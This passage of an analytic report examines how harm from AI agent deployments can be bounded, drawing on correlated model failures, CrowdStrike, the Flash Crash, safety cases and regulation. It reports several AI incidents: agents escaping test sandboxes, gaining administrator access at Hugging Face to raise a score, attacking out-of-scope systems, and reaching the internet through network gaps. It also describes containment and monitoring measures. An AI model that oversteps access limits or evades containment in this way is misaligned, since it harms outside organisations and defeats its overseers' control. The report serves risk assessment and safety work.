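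Two months later, an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions disrupted many of its online services. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) notes that nobody has said publicly whether AI only helped human attackers or an agent carried out the intrusion. The attack came from outside, so any limits the department placed on its own AI systems would have been irrelevant.

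The department took a range of services offline as a precaution but continued to pay pensions and benefits as normal, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). It found no evidence that anyone had compromised personal data, though the investigation was still under way. Because the website and the payments were loosely coupled, the department could shut down the website without stopping the payments, which kept a serious disruption from becoming much worse. However, the attackers may never have tried to interfere with the payments.

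### Wide reach, modest damage

People who doubt that access limits can bound harm can point to OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to reach nothing outside their test but gained administrator-level access at another company. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their testing environments. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot.

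Defenders of access limits can reply that the known damage was modest. The victims lost credentials, some private data and much staff time. No account of these incidents describes a death or a loss anywhere near $1.4 billion. The developers and testers had also switched off safeguards that customers' systems normally have, and OpenAI and Anthropic say those safeguards would have caught or blocked the behaviour.

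The modest damage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the limits that failed weren't what kept it small. A maintainer rejected the malicious code in AISI's test, a public registry removed Mythos 5's package, and one Claude model stopped on its own. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to raise a test score, and destroying the company's data wouldn't have helped. A criminal with the same access might have had good reason to destroy the data or demand a ransom. An assessor estimating the worst credible incident should therefore start from what the agents could have done with their access, which was much more than they did.

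A better argument for access limits is that the limit that failed depended on software. OpenAI's agents could reach a service that could reach the internet, and only the software in between was meant to keep them off it. That software resembles Kletz's example of fire insulation, which protects a plant only while it stays in place. An agent on a network with no route to the outside has no such software to defeat. AISI's December test came close to this arrangement, and its setup error harmed nobody outside.

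Removing the connection limits what agents can do, though. OpenAI had provided the shared service because agents that can't install software can't do much of the work it wanted to test. AISI had opened the internet for a similar reason. The incidents suggest that complete separation is a much better basis for a bound than a guarded connection, but that people will often find they need the connection.

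### Why these cases give no failure rate

Several of the incidents come with a number of runs, but these figures can't be turned into a probability, because they differ enormously and none of them measures how often a working limit fails.

| Reported figure | What it measures | Why it isn't a failure rate for limits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 141,006 runs (Anthropic) | How often a review of old tests found a model breaking into a real organization | The limit was missing because of a setup error, and the total doesn't show how many runs had the same error. |
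| 10 of 122 runs (AISI) | How often agents misused internet access | AISI had granted the access, so no barrier failed. |
| 29.2 percent of runs (AISI) | How often GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in a simulation | Only instructions stood in its way, with the classifiers off. |
| About 700 of tens of thousands of agents (METR) | How many agents joined one attack | The agents shared tools and discoveries, so this was one large failure and not 700 separate ones. |

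News reports are even less help, because companies have no reason to announce that an agent stayed within its access limits. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which can show what kinds of failure occur but leaves out the deployments in which nothing went wrong. Similarly, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements in July, two disclosures in nine days, don't establish a pattern across the industry.

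Failures go unreported too, as Anthropic's three incidents did for up to three months. The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on three things:

reported incidents = deployments × chance that the limit fails × chance that someone notices and reports it

The number of public reports alone does not show how often access limits fail. Ten reports could come from 10,000 deployments if limits fail in 1 in every 100 and a tenth of the failures become public. Ten could also come from a million deployments if limits fail in 1 in every 50,000 and half of the failures become public. The failure rate is 500 times higher in the first case.

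More thorough investigations would narrow the range. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to rerun the models involved, read complete records and search training data to find out how often similar behaviour occurred. Developers could also publish the number of tests in which their limits held.

Even that number would need careful interpretation. AISI's sandbox remained intact in all 122 runs, but no agent tried to break out, so the runs are almost no evidence of how strong it was. Similarly, a refund agent that never attempts a payment over $200 doesn't test the $200 limit. To estimate how often a limit fails, an assessor would have to count the serious attempts to get past it, including the unsuccessful ones, and consider whether the next model will be better at getting past it. For example, both Astra models took over a simulated network in every attempt,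 although GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier failed every time.

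## How far failures spread between separate deployments

Most of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 began inside one company or one test. A regulator or insurer also needs to know how many deployments can fail together, either because they share a fault or because one failure sets off the next.

### One update, 8.5 million computers

The clearest recent example of a shared fault came from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update, and Windows computers running its software began to crash and restart repeatedly, while Mac and Linux computers kept working. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) attributes the crashes to a defect in the update and rules out a cyberattack. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to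 Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*.

The failure hit airlines, hospitals, banks, trains and broadcasters. Parametrix, an insurer of cloud outages, estimated that it cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. Most of the clean-up went faster than the weeks or even months that Foley (2024) expected in *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from the CrowdStrike meltdown*. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97 percent of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July, though some customers took longer.

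A fault in under 1 percent of machines could do this much damage because many of CrowdStrike's customers run services that other people depend on. Its software also works deep inside Windows, so when it failed, the whole computer failed. CrowdStrike sent the update to everyone at once instead of trying it on a small group first. Some customers had chosen to stay a version behind as a precaution, but that setting didn't cover this kind of update. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix computers that were already stuck. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to repair those one at a time unless they could automate the job.

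The loss also depended on what each customer had connected to the failed computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at about $500 million, while rival airlines hit by the same faulty update recovered much sooner. At Delta, the disruption spread to the system for assigning crews, which couldn't catch up with all the schedule changes.

An AI developer that updates a widely used model is in a similar position to CrowdStrike. It could recover faster in one respect, because it can return a model in its own data centre to the previous version for everyone without anyone visiting a computer. Detection might take longer, though, because an agent that has started paying bad refunds can still appear to be working, while a crashed computer is obvious.

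### A thousand limits at once

Suppose 1,000 shops each run a refund agent with the $100,000 bound from the earlier example. If every limit holds, a single event can cost them at most $100 million in direct payments. Whether a loss that large is credible or merely conceivable depends on why the agents fail.

If each of 1,000 agents has a 1 percent chance of reaching its bound in a given year, and the agents fail independently, about ten will do so, at a total cost of about $1 million. The chance of more than 30 failures is below one in 10 million. The chance that all 1,000 fail is one in 10²⁰⁰⁰, which an assessor can ignore.

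Now suppose that a share of each agent's 1 percent comes from a fault in a model that all the shops use. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor.

| Share of each agent's risk that comes from the common fault | Average yearly loss | Chance of losing the full $100 million in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1 percent | $1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50 percent | $1 million | 1 in 200 |
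| All | $1 million | 1 in 100 |

The average loss is the same in every row, as it was with the insurer's 10,000 policies. A tiny shared component is enough to turn an impossible loss into one that an insurer would plan for. No shop could detect the shared component from its own records, because each shop sees the same 1 percent in every row.

Using two models makes the largest loss less likely but a smaller one more likely. In the row with a 50 percent share, if half the shops switch to another model with the same chance of a common fault, the chance of losing at least $50 million in a year rises to about one in 100, twice the old chance of losing $100 million. The chance of losing the full $100 million falls by an amount that depends on how often the two models fail together. If their faults are independent, it falls to about one in 40,000, but if one fault in ten strikes both models, it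 falls only to one in 2,000.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

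Models from the same developer agreed more in their errors, and so did accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. This weakens the case for relying on a variety of models for safety, because the models that companies most want to use are the most likely to share mistakes.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since two unrelated models might both choose a wrong answer that is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. The study tested 38 models, or 703 pairs, on ten sets of questions. It also measured how alike two models' ordinary writing was by compressing their texts together, since texts with shared patterns take up less space.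 On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. Choosing models that write differently might therefore remove about half of the shared failure above chance, although the relationship was modest and doesn't prove that the difference in writing caused the difference in failures.

Kim and colleagues also show how shared errors can affect people even when deployments have no contact with each other. They simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3 percent would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a language model picked at random from a pool of 20, about 20 percent got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been rejected correctly because they were unsuitable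 for the job. But no employer in the simulation could have noticed the pattern from its own decisions.

One can summarize such overlap as a number of independent models. If *n* models have errors of equal size and an average correlation of *ρ* between them, averaging their answers reduces error as much as this many independent models would:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between forecasting agents that used the same model, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models. It concludes that three such models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, but the formula for *n* models with correlation *ρ*, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), gives 1.2. The result approaches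 1 ÷ *ρ* as *n* grows, so at this correlation 1.3 is the upper limit for any number of models.

Forecasting probably exaggerates how often models fail together, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once, human or not. But models also share errors on factual questions, where surprise plays no part. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting doesn't identify which one.

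### What a second model is worth

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports results from 18,000 tasks that were closer to real work than exam questions are. In each task, one agent handed work to another and a fixed program scored the results. When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 90 percent of the tasks on which either failed. Some of that could come from the second agent inheriting bad work. But the link between their failures weakened significantly when one agent used a different model, so sharing a model caused at least part of it. Choosing a model from a different company weakened the link no more than choosing a different model from the same company.

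The 90 percent figure also needs careful interpretation because it depends on how often each agent fails, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out. Suppose one agent fails on 10 tasks in 100 and the other on 20. Even if the second fails every time the first does, both fail on only half of the tasks on which either fails. A company could therefore improve this figure by replacing its second agent with a worse one. For their main comparisons, Bhardwaj and colleagues rely on odds ratios, which don't have this defect.

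Programs written separately can still fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers work separately from the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs written by AI coding agents and a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

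Combining the programs still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three, with the majority deciding each output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68 percent of the trios never failed. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 88 to 91 percent, 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30 percent.

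A vote corrects mistakes that only a minority of the programs make. Voting removed about two-thirds of the failures in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, but only about a quarter in the five-program votes that Nogueira and colleagues studied. The remaining failures occur on inputs that most of the programs get wrong, and these matter when planning for a severe loss. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. If a shop's refund policy can be read in two ways, buying a second model won't settle which reading is right.

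### A shared weakness needs a shared trigger

All these experiments gave the models the same question, but separate deployments usually get different ones. If a model mishandles one kind of complaint in a thousand, the shops that use it will get such complaints on different days, and their losses will look independent even though their agents all have the same weakness.

The losses occur together only if something triggers the weakness everywhere at once. The trigger might be an update, a date, a false news story that all the agents read, or an attacker who has found the right wording and sends it to every shop. So a correlation measured on a test can't go directly into the beta column of the table above. It shows how many deployments are vulnerable together, but the assessor still needs to estimate how often a common trigger occurs. For attackers, records of past frequency wouldn't settle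 that estimate.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared errors that reach every agent with errors that reach only one, though within small groups of agents and not between companies. They built six arrangements of cooperating agents from three Qwen models and gave them questions that required combining facts from several documents. An error in the input shared by all the agents lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error given to only one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points.

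The most capable of the three models was the most accurate before the errors were added, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input. The loss also varied with how the agents were connected. Accuracy fell from 34 to 28 percent in a group that reviewed its own work in rounds, the smallest loss among the examples Yu and colleagues give. In a group using the same model in which every agent communicated with every other, it fell from 38 to 8 percent.

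### The Flash Crash

Failures can also spread between systems that have no fault in common. On 6 May 2010, in what is now called the Flash Crash, American share prices fell sharply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The programs that drove the crash followed fixed rules. The account below comes from a joint report that the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published that September.

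A large investor used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts on the S&P 500, an index of big American companies. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though real buyers were disappearing. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

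Each of these programs did what its owner had designed it to do. The seller's rule included a cap on its share of trading, but the cap was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant many willing buyers. It failed because other programs' reactions had made that assumption false.

At 2:45 p.m., an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing fits, and a pause gives buyers a chance to return before the next sale goes through. American authorities later said that a British trader's fake orders had contributed to the fall, but this doesn't change the explanation for the recovery.

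The pause applied to only one market. Many individual shares kept falling after it because traders had withdrawn from those markets too. That afternoon, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their values a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, which probably limited the harm as much as the five-second pause did. If an agent sends money or publishes private records, it may be impossible to undo the action.

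### Errors that agents pass to one another

Language-model agents can influence each other with ordinary sentences, so the paths a failure can take between them are harder to list than orders on an exchange. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent instructions containing a plausible but outdated notice about where to find some data, then watched whether other agents relied on it. In five of the six popular software frameworks they tested for building teams of agents, every agent ended up using the false notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

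How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with one supervisor and several workers, an error that started with the supervisor reached all the agents. An error that started with a worker reached about 10 percent of them in one framework and 16 percent in the other, because it could spread only if the supervisor accepted it.

Xie and colleagues also derive a test for whether an error will initially grow, which plays the same part as *R* in the earlier branching model:

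*β* × *λ* > *δ*

Here *β* is the chance that an agent adopts an error from one neighbour in a round of messages, *δ* is the chance that an agent drops an error it has adopted, and *λ*, the largest eigenvalue of the network, measures how densely the agents are connected. *λ* is 9 for ten agents that all read each other's messages, and 3 for a supervisor exchanging messages with nine workers. If *β* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.4, an error grows in the fully connected team because *βλ* is 0.9, which is more than *δ*, and fades in the supervised team because *βλ* is 0.3, which is less.

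That is not very encouraging, because agents hardly corrected themselves in these experiments. Xie and colleagues' estimates of *δ* were all 0.025 or lower. With so little correction, almost any loop of messages lets the error grow, and loosening the connections mainly slows the growth. The test also doesn't show whether an error will spread down a one-way chain of agents. In such a chain *λ* is zero, so the number of agents passing on the error never multiplies, but the error can still reach the end.

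Unlike most errors, the planted notice had the advantage of being in an agent's instructions. The teams were also small simulations in which agents read each other's work constantly, so they were much more closely connected than two shops that exchange fraud warnings once a day. The experiments show convincingly that agents can turn one false statement into a shared belief, but they don't measure *R* for agents that belong to different companies.

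### When the supplier fails

Model providers have already had failures that reached many customers at once. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT and the interface that other companies' products use to access its models, were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. OpenAI said a new monitoring tool had overloaded the systems that manage its servers. The overload then locked out the engineers trying to remove the tool.

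Using several AI providers doesn't protect against an outage at a company they all depend on. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the web, disrupted ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude together, along with many sites unrelated to AI. A database change had doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors, and the software that read the file couldn't handle the larger size. A shop with one agent on OpenAI's model and another on Anthropic's could have lost both at once.

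For a refund agent, an outage is a milder shared fault than a model that keeps running and makes bad decisions. If the model stops answering, the agent stops paying and customers wait. Outages therefore show how many deployments depend on one supplier, but they are a poor measure of the harm that bad decisions could do. An outage can itself be dangerous, though, for example if a hospital relies on an agent to pass on urgent test results.

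Financial regulators have examined how failures spread because banks share so many suppliers. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates central banks and regulators from the largest economies, said that two of the main ways AI could threaten the financial system were reliance on a few AI suppliers and the similar behaviour of firms using similar models. In a survey of British financial firms published the same month by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, three companies made up 44 percent of the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18 percent in 2022. In October 2025 the board reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked the comparable data they would need to tell which row of the table above describes their banks.

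Nagaraj and Lee make the strongest theoretical case for worrying about failures shared between deployments. They examine how the average loss in the worst cases changes as more firms join. In the example of the 1,000 shops, if failures are independent, the worst 1 percent of years cost about $1,900 per shop. With 10,000 shops, the figure falls to about $1,300 because the average loss per shop varies less from year to year. If half of each shop's risk comes from a shared model, the worst 1 percent of years cost about $50,000 per shop, and adding shops doesn't reduce that.

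Nagaraj and Lee argue that a shared model also attracts attackers, because breaking it takes about the same effort however many firms use it, while the potential gain grows with every firm. They also argue that each firm will spend too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to the others. They conclude that monitoring can't remove this shared risk where the harm is irreversible, and that the remedy is to limit dependence on any one model in advance. The conclusion about monitoring depends partly on the assumption that nobody can intercept an irreversible action in time. If a bank holds payments overnight, monitoring can still help because the payments can be stopped before they go out.

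### What carries over to AI, and the price of variety

Deployments can fail together in two ways, and the evidence for shared faults is much stronger. The CrowdStrike incident shows that one supplier's mistake can disrupt many customers at once, the outages show that AI customers already depend on common suppliers, and the studies of errors show that changing the model removes only part of the overlap. If the agents share a model, an assessor who adds up 1,000 local bounds should therefore treat the $100 million total as credible unless someone can show that a fault would reach only some of them.

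No one has yet measured a large cascade between AI agents that belong to different organizations. OpenAI's agents shared tools and messages when they attacked Hugging Face, but they all came from one company's tests. The Flash Crash and the laboratory teams show how such a cascade could work, but not how likely one is or where it would stop. This matters because a cascade can spread to people and companies outside the 1,000 shops, and the $100 million doesn't include their losses.

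Using different models is a sensible response to shared faults, but it has drawbacks. An organisation with two models has to understand two sets of updates, permissions and odd behaviours, and it needs a rule for deciding between the models when they disagree. Everything then depends on that new rule. The remedy Xie and colleagues propose, a layer that checks each claim before passing it to other agents, kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs. But that layer also holds the most influential position in the network, so a false claim it approved would reach other agents as if it had been verified.

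Backup suppliers can also connect failures that used to be separate. If thousands of shops switch to the same second provider when the first one fails, the surge may bring down the second as well. A shop can avoid this by falling back to a simpler process, such as holding refunds until a clerk reviews them. That is slower than using a second model, but it doesn't share the model's mistakes, and it works while both providers are down.

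## What it takes to justify a bound and keep it valid

An insurer or regulator told that a deployment can't cause more than a certain amount of harm will ask for reasons. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies give those reasons in a safety case. A safety case is an argument, so showing that one of its premises is false refutes it.

Suppose a shop claims that its refund agent can't cause more than $100,000 of harm between daily reviews. That is true only if:

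1. The shop's list of what the agent can reach is complete.
2. Something outside the model enforces each limit.
3. The total includes faults that the agent shares with other systems, and harm that its actions cause elsewhere.
4. Someone can stop the agent within a stated time.
5. The shop redoes the argument whenever anything it depends on changes.

An assessor who is 95 percent sure of each of the five premises should be less sure of the claim. The chance that all five hold is 77 percent if her doubts are unrelated, and could be as low as 75 percent if they are related. To be 99 percent sure of the claim however her doubts are related, she would have to reduce her doubt about each premise to 0.2 percent. If a premise is false, the loss may still be small, but the argument no longer gives a reason to expect that.

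### Testing each premise

The shop can support the claim that its list is complete by blocking every connection that isn't on it, searching for forgotten credentials, and hiring testers to look for other routes. Searches that find nothing make the claim more likely but don't prove it, because a single missed route would make it false.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had reached the internet indirectly, so the plan in OpenAI's technical report also restricts "transitive" access, where another service connects to the internet on the agent's behalf. But OpenAI later disclosed that on 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access through a gap in the network settings. The company had been tightening its networks for two months, and its list of routes to the internet was still incomplete.

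The second premise excludes any measure that works by making the model behave better. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it gives customers of its coding agent cut the models' tendency to attack forbidden systems by more than 99 percent. That makes attacks much rarer but doesn't limit the damage an attack could do, so the assessor can't count it towards a bound.

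The best evidence for a limit outside the model is that capable attackers have tried to defeat it and failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet and cross security boundaries. One success refutes the premise that the limit holds, and earlier failures are weaker evidence about a more capable model.

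OpenAI's technical report also advises companies never to assume that a single control is fully robust, and to use several independent ones. For high-risk work, its plan puts one network barrier around each sandbox and another around the whole cluster of computers. A company can test whether the two barriers are independent by switching one off and checking that the other holds. It should also check who can change them, because an attacker who took over an account that controls both could remove both.

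Shared faults and onward effects are the hardest to document. The shop can ask its AI supplier whether updates reach every customer at once, and ask the lenders who read its records what they would do with a false entry, but it can't see how many other shops use the same model. The premise fails if two deployments that the case treated as separate go wrong together, or if the loss falls on someone the case left out. The shop could much more easily support the narrower claim that the agent can't *pay out* more than $100,000, but an insurer of 1,000 shops couldn't tell from that how much they could all lose together.

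The fourth premise needs a time in minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is in the system that runs the models, so OpenAI doesn't depend on each research team to build its own.

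Those times add up to a little over an hour. An agent that paid one $200 refund a second, with no cap on the number, could pay out about $727,000 in that time. Only $7,000 of that would go out in the final 35 seconds, so a faster switch would hardly help. The hour also excludes the time before anyone or anything detects a problem. An hour would have been too slow to stop Knight Capital's faulty trading, which lasted 45 minutes.

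A company can measure its real stopping time with unannounced drills, timed from the moment the fault begins. A single response slower than the stated figure refutes it. The drills should test people as well as equipment, since in June OpenAI's staff let the agents continue after an alert. OpenAI says it is working on a way to end tests automatically if the staff on call don't answer.

The last premise also concerns time. OpenAI warns in its report that several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can create a security gap. Suppose the shop and its suppliers make 20 changes a week, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a premise false. After 1,000 changes, or about a year, the chance that at least one premise has become false is 63 percent. If the shop rechecks the premises every week and finds every break, the chance that a premise becomes false between one check and the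 next is about 2 percent.

A record that links each change to a new check would support this premise, and an unassessed change would refute it. New knowledge should also prompt a review. In July 2026 OpenAI paused its employees' access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't captured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

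### The conditions within which a claim holds

Designers of self-driving cars specify the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car should work properly, called its operational design domain. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in a storm, so a safety claim about the first setting gives little reason to think the car is safe in the others.

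In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, proposed defining such a domain for every AI system. She divides it into five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at risk. The assessor looks for hazards by working through combinations of these categories. For example, if a skin-cancer detector is trained on too few images of dark-skinned patients, it may miss their cancers. An assessor who looked only at average accuracy might never find this.

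Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment, which she treats as a kind of design requirement. An agent can do exactly what its owner wants and still hurt someone. If the shop's refund policy is unfair to some customers, an agent that follows it perfectly will treat them unfairly. A safety case therefore has to cover harm from the system working as intended as well as harm from malfunctions.

General-purpose models are hard to assess with this method because they have so many uses. Khlaaf's list allows about 108,500 combinations across 17 areas of application, counting only the main entries in each category. Choosing one area cuts that to about 6,400, many of which an assessor could dismiss quickly. Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use, and she points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. She considers the risks of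 a general-purpose model "intractable" to evaluate without a defined domain.

The refund agent's domain might be English-language requests from the shop's own customers, about orders of up to $200, on days when a reviewer is at work. The agent must also run on one named version of the model. The payment service can enforce the amount, and the shop can switch the agent off on holidays. The subject of the conversation is harder to control, because a customer can type anything, including a supplier's invoice or a false instruction from head office. A car can often detect heavy rain and ask the driver to take over, but it is much less clear how a language model would reliably notice that a conversation had left its domain.

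The shop should therefore base its bound on conditions that equipment outside the model can check. A general assistant on an employee's computer, with a web browser and permission to run code, has few such conditions. Someone could define its domain as "whatever the employee asks", but that would exclude little.

Khlaaf's paper also gives a reason to prefer a bound to an estimated failure rate. She argues that fault trees suit hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software fails from design flaws. In machine learning, the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns. Her own method still ranks each hazard by severity and frequency, though she accepts that nobody yet knows how to determine the frequencies well. A bound doesn't need these frequencies, but it depends heavily on the stated conditions.

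### How OpenAI argues for its safeguards

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, but the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also reduced its research systems' permanent permissions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. After the September incident, it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

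These pauses show that a developer can stop its own work once it is alarmed, but Help Net Security reports significant costs and delays to research. The expanded monitoring alone adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a general rule requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star." The company acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

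*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how the reviews would work. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff leave a priority alert unanswered for too long, the run pauses automatically. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run if it discovers a flaw that might invalidate the case.

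The dissenting report is the most promising part, because a team that wants to continue its own training run has little reason to look hard for a mistake in its argument. But the author of the dissent and the senior leaders all work for the company that wants the model, and a veto is useful only if someone will use it when a release is due. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees warned executives about poor monitoring of tests months before the July attack. The employees said the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes safety concerns seriously but needs to improve its security faster.

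The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal also doesn't cover the use of a finished model by employees or customers, just reinforcement learning, so it wouldn't apply to the refund agent. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the plan would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

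By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was training frontier models without live internet access. It also said developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. During training, OpenAI depends mainly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet fully trust the models' alignment. Once employees and customers use a model, it gets wider access, and alignment and controls built into the product become more important.

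This is a reasonable way to develop a useful product, but a bound becomes harder to justify as access grows. OpenAI can decide what the model can reach in a closed training environment, but on a customer's computer that depends largely on what the customer has connected. The second premise also weakens because the company relies more on the model to behave well.

Around the start of December, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, proposing that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. For the first level, the test would focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but the scores it has published come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI also did not specify who would enforce the limits.

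### Who may check the argument

To test the five premises, an outside checker would need the full list of access, the record of changes and permission to attack the controls. A published summary of the safety case wouldn't be enough.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mostly concern the company that supplies the model, so a Commission expert could examine the model behind the refund agent without learning whether one shop's payment service counts every refund.

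Internal tests are another difficult case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with EU law and California's SB 53 in mind, applies its risk assessments to covered models that OpenAI has released. For internal use, it applies them only "in some cases", for risks that come from getting around human oversight. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, mostly with a model OpenAI never meant to release.

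American states have also taken up outside checks, with SB 315 in Illinois and an audit law in California. In September, Lehane (2026), who runs global affairs at OpenAI, said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wants mandatory national safety rules based on capability and will support state legislation until Congress acts.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and sets no legal penalty for a company that fails to hire an auditor. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Common standards would make safety cases easier to compare, but the companies would be writing standards that they themselves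 have to meet.

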